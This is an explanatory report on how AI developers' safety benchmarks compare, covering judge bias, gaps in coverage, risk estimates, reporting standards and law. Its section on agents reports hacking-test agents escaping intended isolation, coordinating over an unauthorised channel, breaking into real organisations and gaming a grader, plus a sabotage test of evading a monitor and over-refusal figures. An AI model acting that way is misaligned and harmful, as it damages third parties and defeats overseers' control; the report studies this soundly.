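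Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better on most of these tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, often without needing a pretext. But o3 also refused harmless requests most often, scoring high for inappropriate refusal in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. The comparison also depended on the method, since o3 did no better than the Claude models when Anthropic used a different automated tester that tried many short conversations.

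Both companies warned against using the results as a ranking. OpenAI said it was "not aiming for exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", because each company knew its own models better and had more access to them. Bowman and colleagues were more interested in which behaviours appeared at all than in precise differences. They considered the absolute scores meaningless because they depended on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting scenarios, but they thought clear gaps between models usually reflected real differences in behaviour.

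Bowman and colleagues expected such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they take a lot of organising and testers often lack experience with the other company's models. They argued that publishing the test materials would let more developers and outsiders run the same tests.

### How a shared set-up can favour one system

Testing every model with the same set-up can put some models at a disadvantage. Anthropic's testers had OpenAI's models use software tools through a text format built for Claude, instead of the dedicated function in OpenAI's API. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with this format in about 6% of all conversations. Anthropic's software also did not carry the models' hidden reasoning over from one turn to the next, which probably hurt o3 and o4-mini most.

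The loss of hidden reasoning may have made OpenAI's models look safer as well as less capable. Anthropic's sabotage test used the tool functions built into each company's API but still did not keep the reasoning between turns. The Claude models were much more successful at completing a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Success required general skill with tools as well as stealth, and Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to how capable each model was under these conditions.

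OpenAI had to make a similar choice in a test where the model acts as a maths tutor and must not give away the answer. OpenAI's models accept instructions through a system prompt and a developer message, but Claude had no equivalent of the developer message. OpenAI used only the system prompt in its comparison so that every model received instructions in the same way, but this meant its own models scored below their best. When it added the developer message, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 rose to above 0.75. Which version is fairer depends on whether the reader wants to compare the models or the protection a customer could get from them.

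The judge can also favor one company's style of answer. On StrongREJECT, the Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read many of the supposed failures and concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors. In one case, a landlord who disliked children and disabled people asked what to tell prospective tenants. Claude Sonnet 4 openly declined to help him discriminate and passed. Claude Opus 4 skipped the refusal and listed lawful criteria, such as income and rental history, to apply equally to everyone. The judge marked this as a failure. Such errors affected every model but were more common for Claude, so the scores alone exaggerated the lead of OpenAI's reasoning models.

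Some of OpenAI's tests may have been biased in the other direction. Its staff wrote the conversations that test obedience to the system prompt by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, then replayed them to Claude. OpenAI therefore expected Claude to do well on these tests. Claude may have had other weaknesses that nobody had looked for.

The choice of questions may have affected Qwen3-VL in the same way in Ma and colleagues' study, which used an open Qwen model to remove easy questions from ALERT, Flames and BBQ. Questions that are hard for one Qwen model are probably hard for others, so the filter may partly explain Qwen3-VL's score of 45% on BBQ. That score affects the ranking, because without BBQ, Qwen3-VL would average 89.0%, one point behind GPT-5.2 and ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 85.3%. On the other four benchmarks, the judge was also a Qwen model, which could have raised Qwen3-VL's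 scores if the two models had similar standards of safety. Ma and colleagues did not test for either effect.

### Hidden differences and real similarities

A difference between models is easier to trust when it appears in tests with different questions, judges and set-ups. For example, three evaluators ranked OpenAI's o3 ahead of GPT-4.1 on safety. The gap looks trivial on HELM Safety, where o3 averages 0.98 and GPT-4.1 averages 0.96. But GPT-4.1's risk score on Fortress is more than three times as high as o3's, and Anthropic's testers found GPT-4.1 far more willing to help with misuse.

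The evidence for a gap between OpenAI's and Google's models under attack is also fairly strong. Ma and colleagues found a gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and FAR.AI later found a much larger one between GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal attack on GPT-5.5 either, so the result does not depend on a single OpenAI model.

Tests under the same conditions also show some similarities. OpenAI's o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning differ by about one point in their Fortress risk scores, which is within the margin of error, and by roughly one refused prompt in 500 on over-refusal. Refusing more prompts tends to lower a model's risk score but raise its over-refusal, so a match on both measures is better evidence of similarity than a match on one, though only for the subjects Fortress covers.

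The tie between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on FAR.AI's leaderboard is weaker evidence that the models are similar. Both withstood every attack in the test, so it could not measure any difference between them. Harder attacks might show that one is much easier to defeat.

Two tests produced opposite rankings of Grok and Gemini. Grok 4.1 Fast gave safe answers more often than Gemini 3 Pro under Ma and colleagues' attacks, while FAR.AI found more universal attacks against Grok 4.5 than against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests used different model versions, attacks and subjects. They also used different measures, since FAR.AI counted attacks that work reliably and Ma and colleagues averaged over all answers. Either company could cite the test that favors it to claim that its models are safer than the other's.

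## What the shared benchmarks leave out

Outside testers can compare developers only on dangers that already have a test. Yu and colleagues' review of 210 safety benchmarks gives a broad picture of those dangers. They searched machine-learning, language and fairness conferences, and a preprint library, for papers that mentioned a benchmark and a safety-related term such as "bias", "privacy" or "red teaming". They kept papers in English that introduced a safety benchmark and coded the benchmarks in batches. They found no new patterns after the first 160 and stopped at 210. One author coded each benchmark and a second checked the result.

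| Feature | Benchmarks (of 210) |
|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of test data | 186 |
| Tests known risks with preset triggers | 170 |
| Relies mainly or only on pass or fail rates | 166 |
| Tests a single message and answer | 143 |
| States which risks it does not cover | 72 |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 |
| Gives a principled reason for those levels | 14 |

The 170 benchmarks in the second row cover risks that researchers know about and understand, such as toxic language or a published list of jailbreaks. Another 33 test for new forms of a known risk, for example by using a program to generate fresh jailbreaks. Five cover problems that specialists understand but safety testers usually overlook, such as models doing worse on data unlike their training data. Only two test for behaviour that nobody predicted. In one, several AI agents interact while researchers watch for harmful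 patterns.

These counts include only published benchmarks, so they leave out companies' private tests. Each benchmark counts once, no matter how many developers use it. Yu and colleagues call their counts "indicative trends" because classifying the benchmarks required judgment. A preset trigger is not a flaw in itself, since a repeatable test needs one. The imbalance matters because a developer could do well on dozens of these benchmarks without anyone having looked for an unfamiliar problem.

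About two-thirds of benchmarks do not document their gaps, so readers cannot allow for them. Even a broad benchmark can leave out a lot. AIR-Bench 2024 drew its categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies, and found that the most comprehensive of three earlier benchmarks covered 71% of the detailed categories. AIR-Bench itself tests only single messages, so it cannot show a user gradually manipulating a model, or a model gradually manipulating a user.

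### Why a failure rate is not a risk

Safety engineers describe a risk by how likely a harmful event is and how bad it would be. A benchmark's failure rate gives only the share of a fixed list of requests that a system handled badly. To estimate risk, one also needs to know how often people send such requests and how much harm each failure does:

expected harm = failure rate × frequency of such requests × harm per failure.

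Yu and colleagues multiply the first two factors to produce estimates for Claude 3 Haiku in four subjects, using refusal rates from AIR-Bench. The last column below shows the products recalculated from the inputs printed in their paper.

| Subject | Refusal rate | Share of chats | Printed result | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.05% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.14% | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
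| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.79% | 1.15 × 10⁻² | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 5.93% | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 9.0 × 10⁻³ |

The results for violence and sexual content do not follow from their inputs. For violence, (1 − 0.806) × 0.0079 is about 0.0015, not 0.0115. A fuller table in the paper's appendix gives Haiku's refusal rate as 80.6% for sexual content and 84.8% for violence, so the main table swaps the two subjects' refusal rates and results but not their shares of chats. With the appendix's rates, the estimates are about 11,500 unrefused requests per million queries for sexual content and 1,200 for violence.

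The correction makes sexual content the subject with the highest exposure. Yu and colleagues name violence in their main text, and a company that relied on their table could focus on the wrong subject. Their broader conclusion still holds, because Haiku's refusal rates for hate and sexual content differ by about 15 percentage points while the estimated exposures differ roughly 170-fold.

The shares of chats are the weakest input. They come from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of more than a million conversations with a free chatbot that required no account. The paper warns that this anonymity may have attracted people who wanted toxic content. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 5.93% of WildChat as sexual, but only 0.08% of ShareGPT, another collection of chats. With ShareGPT's figures, Haiku's estimated exposure falls to about 155 per million for sexual content and 91 for violence, so the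 gap between them shrinks from almost tenfold to less than twofold. A company could get better estimates from its own traffic, but outsiders don't have that data.

Weighting by frequency can also reverse the ranking of two models, although Yu and colleagues say their method preserves rankings. In their data, Claude 3 Opus refused 84.4% of all AIR-Bench requests and Haiku refused 82.7%. But Opus refused only 68.8% of the sexual requests, which are by far the most common in WildChat. Across the four subjects in the table, Opus has an estimated 20,000 unrefused requests per million queries and Haiku about 12,800, so Opus would comply with more of the requests that WildChat's users sent, despite its better benchmark score.

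In these estimates, an explicit story for an adult and advice on self-harm each add one to the total. Severity scales are meant to fix this. Of the 36 benchmarks that use such a scale, most base the levels on their authors' opinion or on labels from a language model, or give no reason for them. The spacing of the levels also matters. For a small benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues asked experts to weight a four-level clinical scale. The levels became 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so a case at the top level counts ten times as much as one at the second. If the levels had been numbered from 0 to 3, it would have counted three times as much.

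On that benchmark's scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave responses below the "good" standard 12.5% of the time. That rate doesn't reflect how many people use each model or how far short its responses fall. Yu and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol's total burden of potential harm is about 14 times as large, mainly because they assume that 59% of teenagers use ChatGPT and 3% use Claude. But dividing each model's burden by its estimated number of conversations gives about 0.34 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.5 for Claude Sonnet 5, which suggests that Claude's responses fell further short on average.

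The mental-health figures are rough. The automated judge agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items, and Yu and colleagues assumed how often teenagers use chatbots for this purpose. Each company's number of conversations should also be proportional to its share of users, but the printed figure for Google's Gemini is nearly twice what its share implies. The calculation is more useful for showing what a failure rate omits than for comparing these companies.

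A second example, on copyright, shows how much rare but severe outcomes can matter. Yu and colleagues multiply GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% failure rate on copyright requests with human-written jailbreaks by the share of chats that contain a known jailbreak (about 1%), the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit (0.2%), 3.65 million queries a year and a typical court award of $31,591. The product is about $14,000 a year, or $10,000 to the nearest power of ten. But the typical award is an average on a logarithmic scale, and some awards run to millions of dollars. If awards follow a log-normal distribution, the ordinary average is about 13 times as high, and so is the expected cost.

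Some researchers doubt that such calculations suit AI, because failures often come from interactions between people, software and institutions rather than from a component that breaks at a known rate. Yu and colleagues reply that the same is true of nuclear power and aviation, where engineers use rough estimates to find the largest risks and then add a safety margin. Their reply is persuasive for common failures, such as answering requests that should be refused, but less so for events that have never happened, because there is no frequency to put into the formula.

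### Long conversations, other languages and harm over time

A test of one message and one answer leaves out much of how people use chatbots. WildChat reports that users' requests were often vague, so they needed several messages to get what they wanted, and that users often changed the subject partway through. A model might refuse a harmful request in the first message but comply after twenty messages of friendly role-play.

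*Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) gives some evidence that a benchmark can miss harmful behavior if it stops after the first answer. In the study, companion chatbots, which play a friend or partner, matched their users' levels of harassment and sexual content, but only in later turns. They went along with harmful content in 45–70% of cases and rarely refused. The study collected conversations in which an automated tool had already flagged the chatbot's own words, so these rates may be higher than in companion chats generally.

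Developers' private tests cover some of what shared benchmarks leave out. Anthropic, for example, tests whole conversations. Shared benchmarks are harder to extend to whole conversations because the user's second message depends on the model's first answer. If a tester uses a fixed script, later messages may make no sense as replies. If another model plays the user, two systems may receive different messages, and then they are no longer being compared on the same test.

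Yu and colleagues reviewed only papers written in English and did not record the language of the test items, so their review cannot show how many benchmarks cover other languages. Other evidence suggests that this coverage matters. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast did far worse in Chinese than in English under one of Ma and colleagues' attacks. Separate English and Chinese versions of a test may still not be enough, because WildChat's users often mixed languages, sometimes within a single sentence.

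Harm that builds up over time is harder still to test. Yu and colleagues cite an estimate that 5.4 million American teenagers have used generative AI for mental-health advice. A benchmark can grade what a chatbot writes to a teenager, but it can't show whether talking to the chatbot every night for six months leaves that teenager more isolated. To find out, researchers would have to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who don't use chatbots, which none of the nine safety benchmarks on Stanford's list does. Even the mental-health benchmark estimates exposure to poor responses, not how many people came to harm.

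### Agents that went beyond their instructions

Two disclosures in the summer of 2026 make it possible to check whether common benchmarks cover the behaviour of AI agents. In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, the collection of hacking tasks, with fewer safeguards than its products have. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got online, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

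OpenAI gave researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to its records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some joined after writing in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, while others declined. METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read the records, so details may be wrong, but OpenAI does not dispute the main events.

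Anthropic then searched its own records for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search found six test runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The break-ins affected three organisations, and the two that Anthropic had reached had not noticed. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

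The commonly reported benchmarks would probably not have revealed this behaviour. HarmBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm test whether a model complies when someone asks for harm, and nobody had asked the models to attack these organisations. Cybench and CyberGym could show that a model can break into a computer, but not whether it would leave its assigned target to do so. AgentDojo is somewhat closer, because some of OpenAI's agents followed instructions from other agents without checking them, but it tests instructions planted by an attacker, not messages between agents working together. This assessment is based on what the benchmarks measure, since neither company reports having run them on the models to check.

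Even the score on ExploitGym, the benchmark in use at the time, would not have revealed the attack on Hugging Face. Many agents had already found a way to produce the correct answers without solving their tasks. They kept going because they expected the grading program to check their method, but OpenAI's version checked only the answer. The attack therefore did not raise the score, though the earlier cheating could have. A reader who saw only the final percentage might have concluded that the models had become better at hacking.

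The score would also not have shown that the trouble started with tasks no OpenAI model had ever solved. These were 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Tasks that every model fails don't help rank models, but they can show what an agent does when it is stuck. A benchmark also scores each task separately, so it would not have recorded that agents on different tasks were working together.

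Rarity is another obstacle. Anthropic's six runs amount to about one in 23,500. If such runs occurred at random at that rate, a benchmark of 1,000 items would have about a 4% chance of including at least one. The six runs were clustered, however, with four coming from a single scenario whose fictional company shared its name with a real website. A tester who knew to build that scenario could have seen the behaviour often, but Anthropic learned of it only by searching the records.

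Companies also disagree about what such a test should count as a failure. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had reason to believe that everything they could reach was part of an exercise. Yet the three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on, Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise, and a newer internal model stopped. Anthropic cautions that these were separate incidents, not a controlled comparison. A benchmark that counted only break-ins would give all three models the same result, even though stopping was clearly the best response.

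Developers have run their own tests for related behaviour, including the scheming and sabotage tests in the 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. The GPT-6 Astra card includes a test of this kind, with planted targets. But no other company has published a result on the same test, so readers cannot tell whether Astra is less likely than competing models to attack the infrastructure around it.

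Monitoring would have caught the problem sooner than a benchmark. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring system on these tests. When it later ran the system on the agents' written reasoning, it found that the system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team had also seen an agent using the unauthorised channel, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant that was. The model mainly responsible was for internal use only, so even perfect benchmarks in OpenAI's public system cards might never have covered it.

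### How benchmark developers see their own tests

The people who build benchmarks know about many of these gaps. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five of them for about an hour each between November 2025 and January 2026. Four worked in industry and one at a university, and their benchmarks covered subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health. They said that safety benchmarks should measure progress, allow comparisons between companies and hold developers accountable.

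The people who built the benchmarks often didn't know whether anyone used them. One had published his online and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether other developers had adopted it. Those in industry said they based their safety decisions on internal tests, records of real use, user feedback and deliberate attacks, not on published benchmarks. One thought that companies sometimes publicised benchmarks as part of a "PR campaign", because a bad score has no clear consequences.

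Only one of the five developers regularly updated his benchmark. He gives each set of questions an expiry date because he assumes that AI companies will train on them once they are public. The others had made no updates and planned none because they lacked time, money or new data. The developer who had heard nothing about his benchmark's use also saw little reason to keep improving it. Lack of use and lack of maintenance can reinforce each other, because companies have less reason to adopt an outdated test.

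They also disagreed about what to do when human graders disagree. One, who worked on mental health, held repeated training sessions because even psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm. Another thought a benchmark should preserve such disagreement, since a stereotype familiar in Western countries may not exist elsewhere. Training graders to agree gives a single score that is easier to compare. Preserving their disagreement would show whether two systems suit different groups of users, but it would not produce the simple ranking that readers of system cards usually want.

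Five interviews are far too few to establish how common any of these views are. Li and colleagues recruited mainly through their own professional contacts and social media, and could not check what the participants told them. The finding about internal tests also needs qualifying, because xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have published results on public benchmarks. Companies may run these benchmarks mainly for the public and base their decisions on other evidence. That would fit both the interviews and the system cards, but the study can't confirm it.

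### What benchmarks do well

Li and colleagues see public benchmarks as a complement to companies' internal tests and do not recommend abandoning them. Cost is one reason to keep them. METR estimates that its investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, on top of the time METR's researchers spent on site. The investigation produced a detailed account of one week at one company. A tester can send a few hundred fixed questions to dozens of models for far less, and repeat the test whenever a new model appears.

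Fixed questions also make results repeatable. Encarnación and colleagues criticise current practice but accept that benchmarks allow standardised and reproducible comparisons. A skilled attacker may find a weakness that no benchmark covers, but a second attacker may not find it again unless someone writes test items for it.

Because benchmarks are repeatable, they are especially good at catching regressions, where a new version does worse than the old one. Suppose Alder's chatbot handled 98% of 400 self-harm requests safely, and an update meant to make it friendlier lowers the figure to 90%. The margin of error on the difference is about three percentage points, so the eight-point fall is very unlikely to be chance. Alder can therefore catch the faulty update before releasing it, even though 400 requests are too few to rank its chatbot against a close rival.

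OpenAI turned an unexpected failure into a new, repeatable benchmark, which made it possible to measure a model's behavior under different conditions. The company found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when the model has ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software. OpenAI does not give the underlying rates in its account of the incident, and the finding may not hold for other tasks.

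## Reporting standards and legal rules

OpenAI's 100-fold figure does not show whether the rate of attacks fell from 50% to 0.5% or from 1% to 0.01%. Researchers and government bodies have proposed standards for what testers should publish, partly to close gaps like this one. Some laws also require developers to test their models or publish results, but such a requirement does not by itself require developers to use the same tests.

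### What readers need in order to compare or repeat a test

To compare Birch's score with Alder's, a reader needs a description of Birch's items, system, settings, judge and counting rule. Repeating the test also requires the items themselves, the full prompts, the judge's instructions and access to the same version of the system. Birch could publish the description without releasing the test itself.

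*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators report the purpose of the test and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends confidence intervals for almost every result, since two models that get 83 and 87 of 100 questions right may be equally good.

### STREAM and the tests for chemical and biological risk

STREAM, a checklist from 2025, sets detailed criteria for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The 28 criteria include the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, the number of runs, the uncertainty, a sample question and whether anyone compared an automated judge with human graders. They also cover elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and other methods used to bring out a model's full ability. Without those details, readers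 cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or inadequate testing.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

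The companies often left out different information. For example, all three used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, but Google gave confidence intervals without human scores for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores without confidence intervals. Of the 23 criteria in the overall count, 16 were partly met by at least one report, so each company could improve a good deal by copying the others.

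No report met the other seven. None included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a statement of what evidence would disprove its conclusions. Anthropic, for instance, reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without an example, readers can't tell whether the questions test factual recall or planning ability. Publishing one question would largely resolve this while keeping the other 32 private.

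A test's format can hide a real difference between models. OpenAI asked o3 and its predecessor o1 to pick the single correct answer to each virology question, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later asked both models to pick all the correct answers to each question, which is harder. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, and SecureBio published its recommended one only afterwards. But a reader who saw only the first pair of scores would have concluded that the newer model was no more capable.

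Reed and colleagues' comparison has the same problem. They added human scores to Google's results to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on three more. But on the virology test, the experts had to find every correct answer, while Gemini only had to find one. The researchers note this mismatch in a caption, but it may still make Gemini look stronger against the experts than it is.

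The grades don't measure how well the companies ran their tests. All three reports came out before the checklist, so the companies broke no promise by leaving gaps, and all three models have since had successors. Grading took some judgment, and McCaslin also helped write the checklist, but two people graded most tests independently and the companies could object. The main limit for comparing chatbots like Alder's and Birch's is that STREAM does not cover red-teaming, so a company could meet all its criteria and publish nothing about jailbreaks.

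### Audit cards and Evaluation Cards

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) proposed a template for any kind of AI evaluation. It covers six features, and testers using it should also explain their choices, assumptions and limitations. They scored 20 reports from developers and outside testers on each feature, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a thorough account.

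| Feature | What the tester should disclose | Average score (0–2) | Reports with no information (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | expertise and background | 0.75 | 8 |
| What | the system, the purpose, when results go out of date | 1.25 | 0 |
| How | the procedure and how to interpret scores | 1.15 | 0 |
| Access | access to the system, time, money and computing power | 0.35 | 13 |
| Integrity | who chose the testers and who paid them | 0.15 | 17 |
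| Review | independent checks and a way to correct errors | 1.10 | 2 |

The two weakest features matter most for outside tests. If a tester had a week with Alder's system and two months with Birch's, Alder's might look safer only because the tester had less time to find its faults. Payment could also influence which results a tester emphasises. Scores also varied widely among reports from the same company, with four Google DeepMind documents averaging between 0.56 and 1.44. A high score shows only that a report is open about its process, so a tester who admitted having no independent review and explained why would get full marks for that feature.

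Both STREAM and audit cards depend on someone filling them in. *Evaluation Cards* instead assembles records from published results and flags what is missing. It gives each score a path from a family of benchmarks down to a particular subset and scoring rule. For BBQ, this path could show which of the benchmark's two kinds of question a score covers.

The system's reproducibility test requires only two settings to be reported for an ordinary benchmark, the sampling temperature and the maximum answer length. Even so, 96.5% of the results lacked at least one required setting. For 180 model-benchmark pairs, both a developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the required settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

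These figures may overstate how much developers withhold, because the collection draws partly on leaderboards, which could omit settings that the system cards report. Even the remaining 3.5% may not be repeatable, because the test ignores the hardware and the random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices).

Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairings, so readers usually have no second result to check a score against, and conflicting scores are hard to find. Where different organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases, but the sample is small and the threshold does not account for chance. Among all pairings with more than one reporter, only 7.2% showed a gap that large.

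Only 0.8% of safety results in the collection came from developers alone, compared with 15.1% of results from tests of agents. Independent testing may be stronger for safety than for agents. The collection covers shared benchmarks and mostly excludes companies' private safety tests, so the low figure may also reflect how rarely developers report results from shared safety tests.

### Government guidance covers capability better than behaviour

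On 30 January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published AI 800-2, a draft of its guidance on automated benchmark tests, and it took comments until 31 March. NIST's notice of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes it as voluntary and preliminary. International guidance from July still cited the January draft.

According to DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a French-language summary, testers should record settings such as temperature and reasoning effort. They can also give every agent the same budget, such as 500,000 weighted tokens (tokens are short pieces of text that a model processes), so that none scores higher just by using more computing power. To help detect contamination, the draft recommends canary strings, unique sequences of characters that testers place in the test files. A model that can reproduce the string has probably seen the files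 in training.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the draft's advice to consider publishing the result for each item and to release transcripts. The Princeton researchers, who study AI agents, had used transcripts from a customer-service test to check the agents' actions. They found that the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which the final scores did not show.

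The researchers mainly criticize the draft for concentrating on what models can do. In their study of 14 models, accuracy rose steadily from early 2024 to late 2025 while reliability barely improved. They want testers to run each task several times, reword the instructions, and report both how many failures there were and how serious they were.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has a similar gap. It does not cover tests of refusals, safeguards and propensities, which make up much of what a system card reports about a model's behaviour. The network's ten government members, including the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom and Japan, have therefore agreed most fully on how to test capability, where developers already share more benchmarks.

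Within that narrower field, the network says testers should always grade every model's answers by the same criteria and with the same judge. They may give each model different prompts if the aim is to find the most it can do, since a prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another. Different prompts would be harder to justify in a test of how models behave in ordinary use. The network also recommends checking the judge's verdicts against human ones on a representative sample. It does not specify a separate sample for each model, which would reveal errors that affect one model more than another.

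### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (the potential for large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society) to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. Emmerson and colleagues point out that the Act specifies risks but not which tests give meaningful evidence about them.

The EU's Code of Practice gives developers a way to meet these duties. It prioritises four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. It also requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity, meaning that the test supports the conclusion drawn from it and the result carries over to real use. Alder and Birch could meet all these requirements with entirely different tests. Under the Code, developers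 send their reports to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Officials may therefore be able to make comparisons that the public cannot.

Emmerson and colleagues tried to fill the gap with a public dashboard, the Systemic Risk Index, which assigns 19 existing benchmarks to the Code's four risks. The dashboard does not measure legal compliance, and its host, EuroSafeAI, is not an EU body. It gives Anthropic 73.5 out of 100, OpenAI 67.5, Google 50.9 and Mistral 17.9. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI also served as judges, although they agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other.

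Users can change how the dashboard combines its results. If each item counts only by the model's worst answer to its different versions, models' scores fall by 14 to 37 points. Users can also decide how much a model's general ability should count against it:

score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*.

Here *s* is the safety score, *c* is a measure of ability, and *w* is the weight the user gives to ability. Suppose Alder's model has a safety score of 80 and an ability of 60, and Birch's has 60 and 20. With *w* at 0, Alder leads by 80 to 60. With *w* at 0.5, Birch leads by about 69 to 57, because its model could do less damage if it misbehaved. The test results are the same in both cases, so a regulator that published a single ranking would have to decide how much ability should count.

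In a survey of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. The sample was small and respondents rated their own understanding, but a simple official score could mislead readers in the same way.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to state to what extent outside evaluators took part. It does not prescribe a benchmark, so two companies can comply without producing comparable scores.

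### Whether every developer should take the same test

Even if Alder and Birch each documented their own test perfectly, readers would understand why the scores were not comparable but would still lack a common result. A legal requirement to take one shared test would provide that result, and voluntary reporting has so far produced little overlap in the tests used.

The main objection to a required test is that companies would train their models to pass it. They have more reason to do so than with an optional test, especially if a poor score delays a release. Keeping the questions private makes this harder. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a recent example, DualChem, which Scale AI developed with the US government centre behind the draft guidance. Scale has tested about 30 models on its 600 chemistry questions, which have both legitimate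 and harmful uses. Even when models recognised a question as possibly dangerous, they usually answered it. Scale's head of policy argues that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones.

ISED warns that developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so testers may have to withhold a large share of the set rather than just a few questions. Outsiders could not inspect the withheld questions for faults, but an independent group could review them, and testers could publish samples and release retired questions.

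Governments have some of the tools needed to compare AI models. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a service that runs models on hidden data and scores them all the same way. Participation is voluntary. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the service does not yet compare how models respond to harmful requests.

Detailed disclosure could also help people misuse AI. A full report on a successful jailbreak would include instructions for repeating it. ISED therefore suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer that has to fix the weakness. Under STREAM, a company that withholds sensitive details can still get credit if a third party vouches for those details.

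Some confidential testing already happens. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with fewer safeguards. Officials can learn a lot from such access, but it helps a buyer choose between Alder and Birch only if the testers publish comparable results.

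*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent auditors to see confidential information and publish a redacted report. It proposes four levels of assurance and recommends the first, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for the most capable AI systems. The second level is the near-term goal for leading companies, with auditors seeing more and relying less on what the company tells them. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain business from the proposal, including METR and Apollo Research.

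An audit does not make scores from different tests comparable. An auditor could confirm that Alder's and Birch's systems both scored 98%, that neither company hid bad results and that both followed their own policies, but the companies could still have used different tests. Audits have an advantage over common tests for dangers that no benchmark covers, because auditors can examine how a company monitors its systems and who has to act on a warning.

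Another objection is that a test written into law could become outdated within months, and ISED warns that overly rigid standards may encourage gaming or limit innovation. Lawmakers could instead name a body to maintain the test, publish numbered versions and rerun older models on each one so that scores stay comparable. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that an audit's conclusions lapse when an important assumption no longer holds, for example after a major change to the model.

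A regulator could also require companies to publish their results but set no pass mark. Companies would still want a good score, but a one-point difference would not decide whether they could release a model. They could keep using their own tests for risks specific to their products. Such a rule would suit behaviour that testers can already provoke and grade fairly well, such as answering plainly harmful requests. It would be premature for the kind of attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face, because developers have no established common test for it yet.
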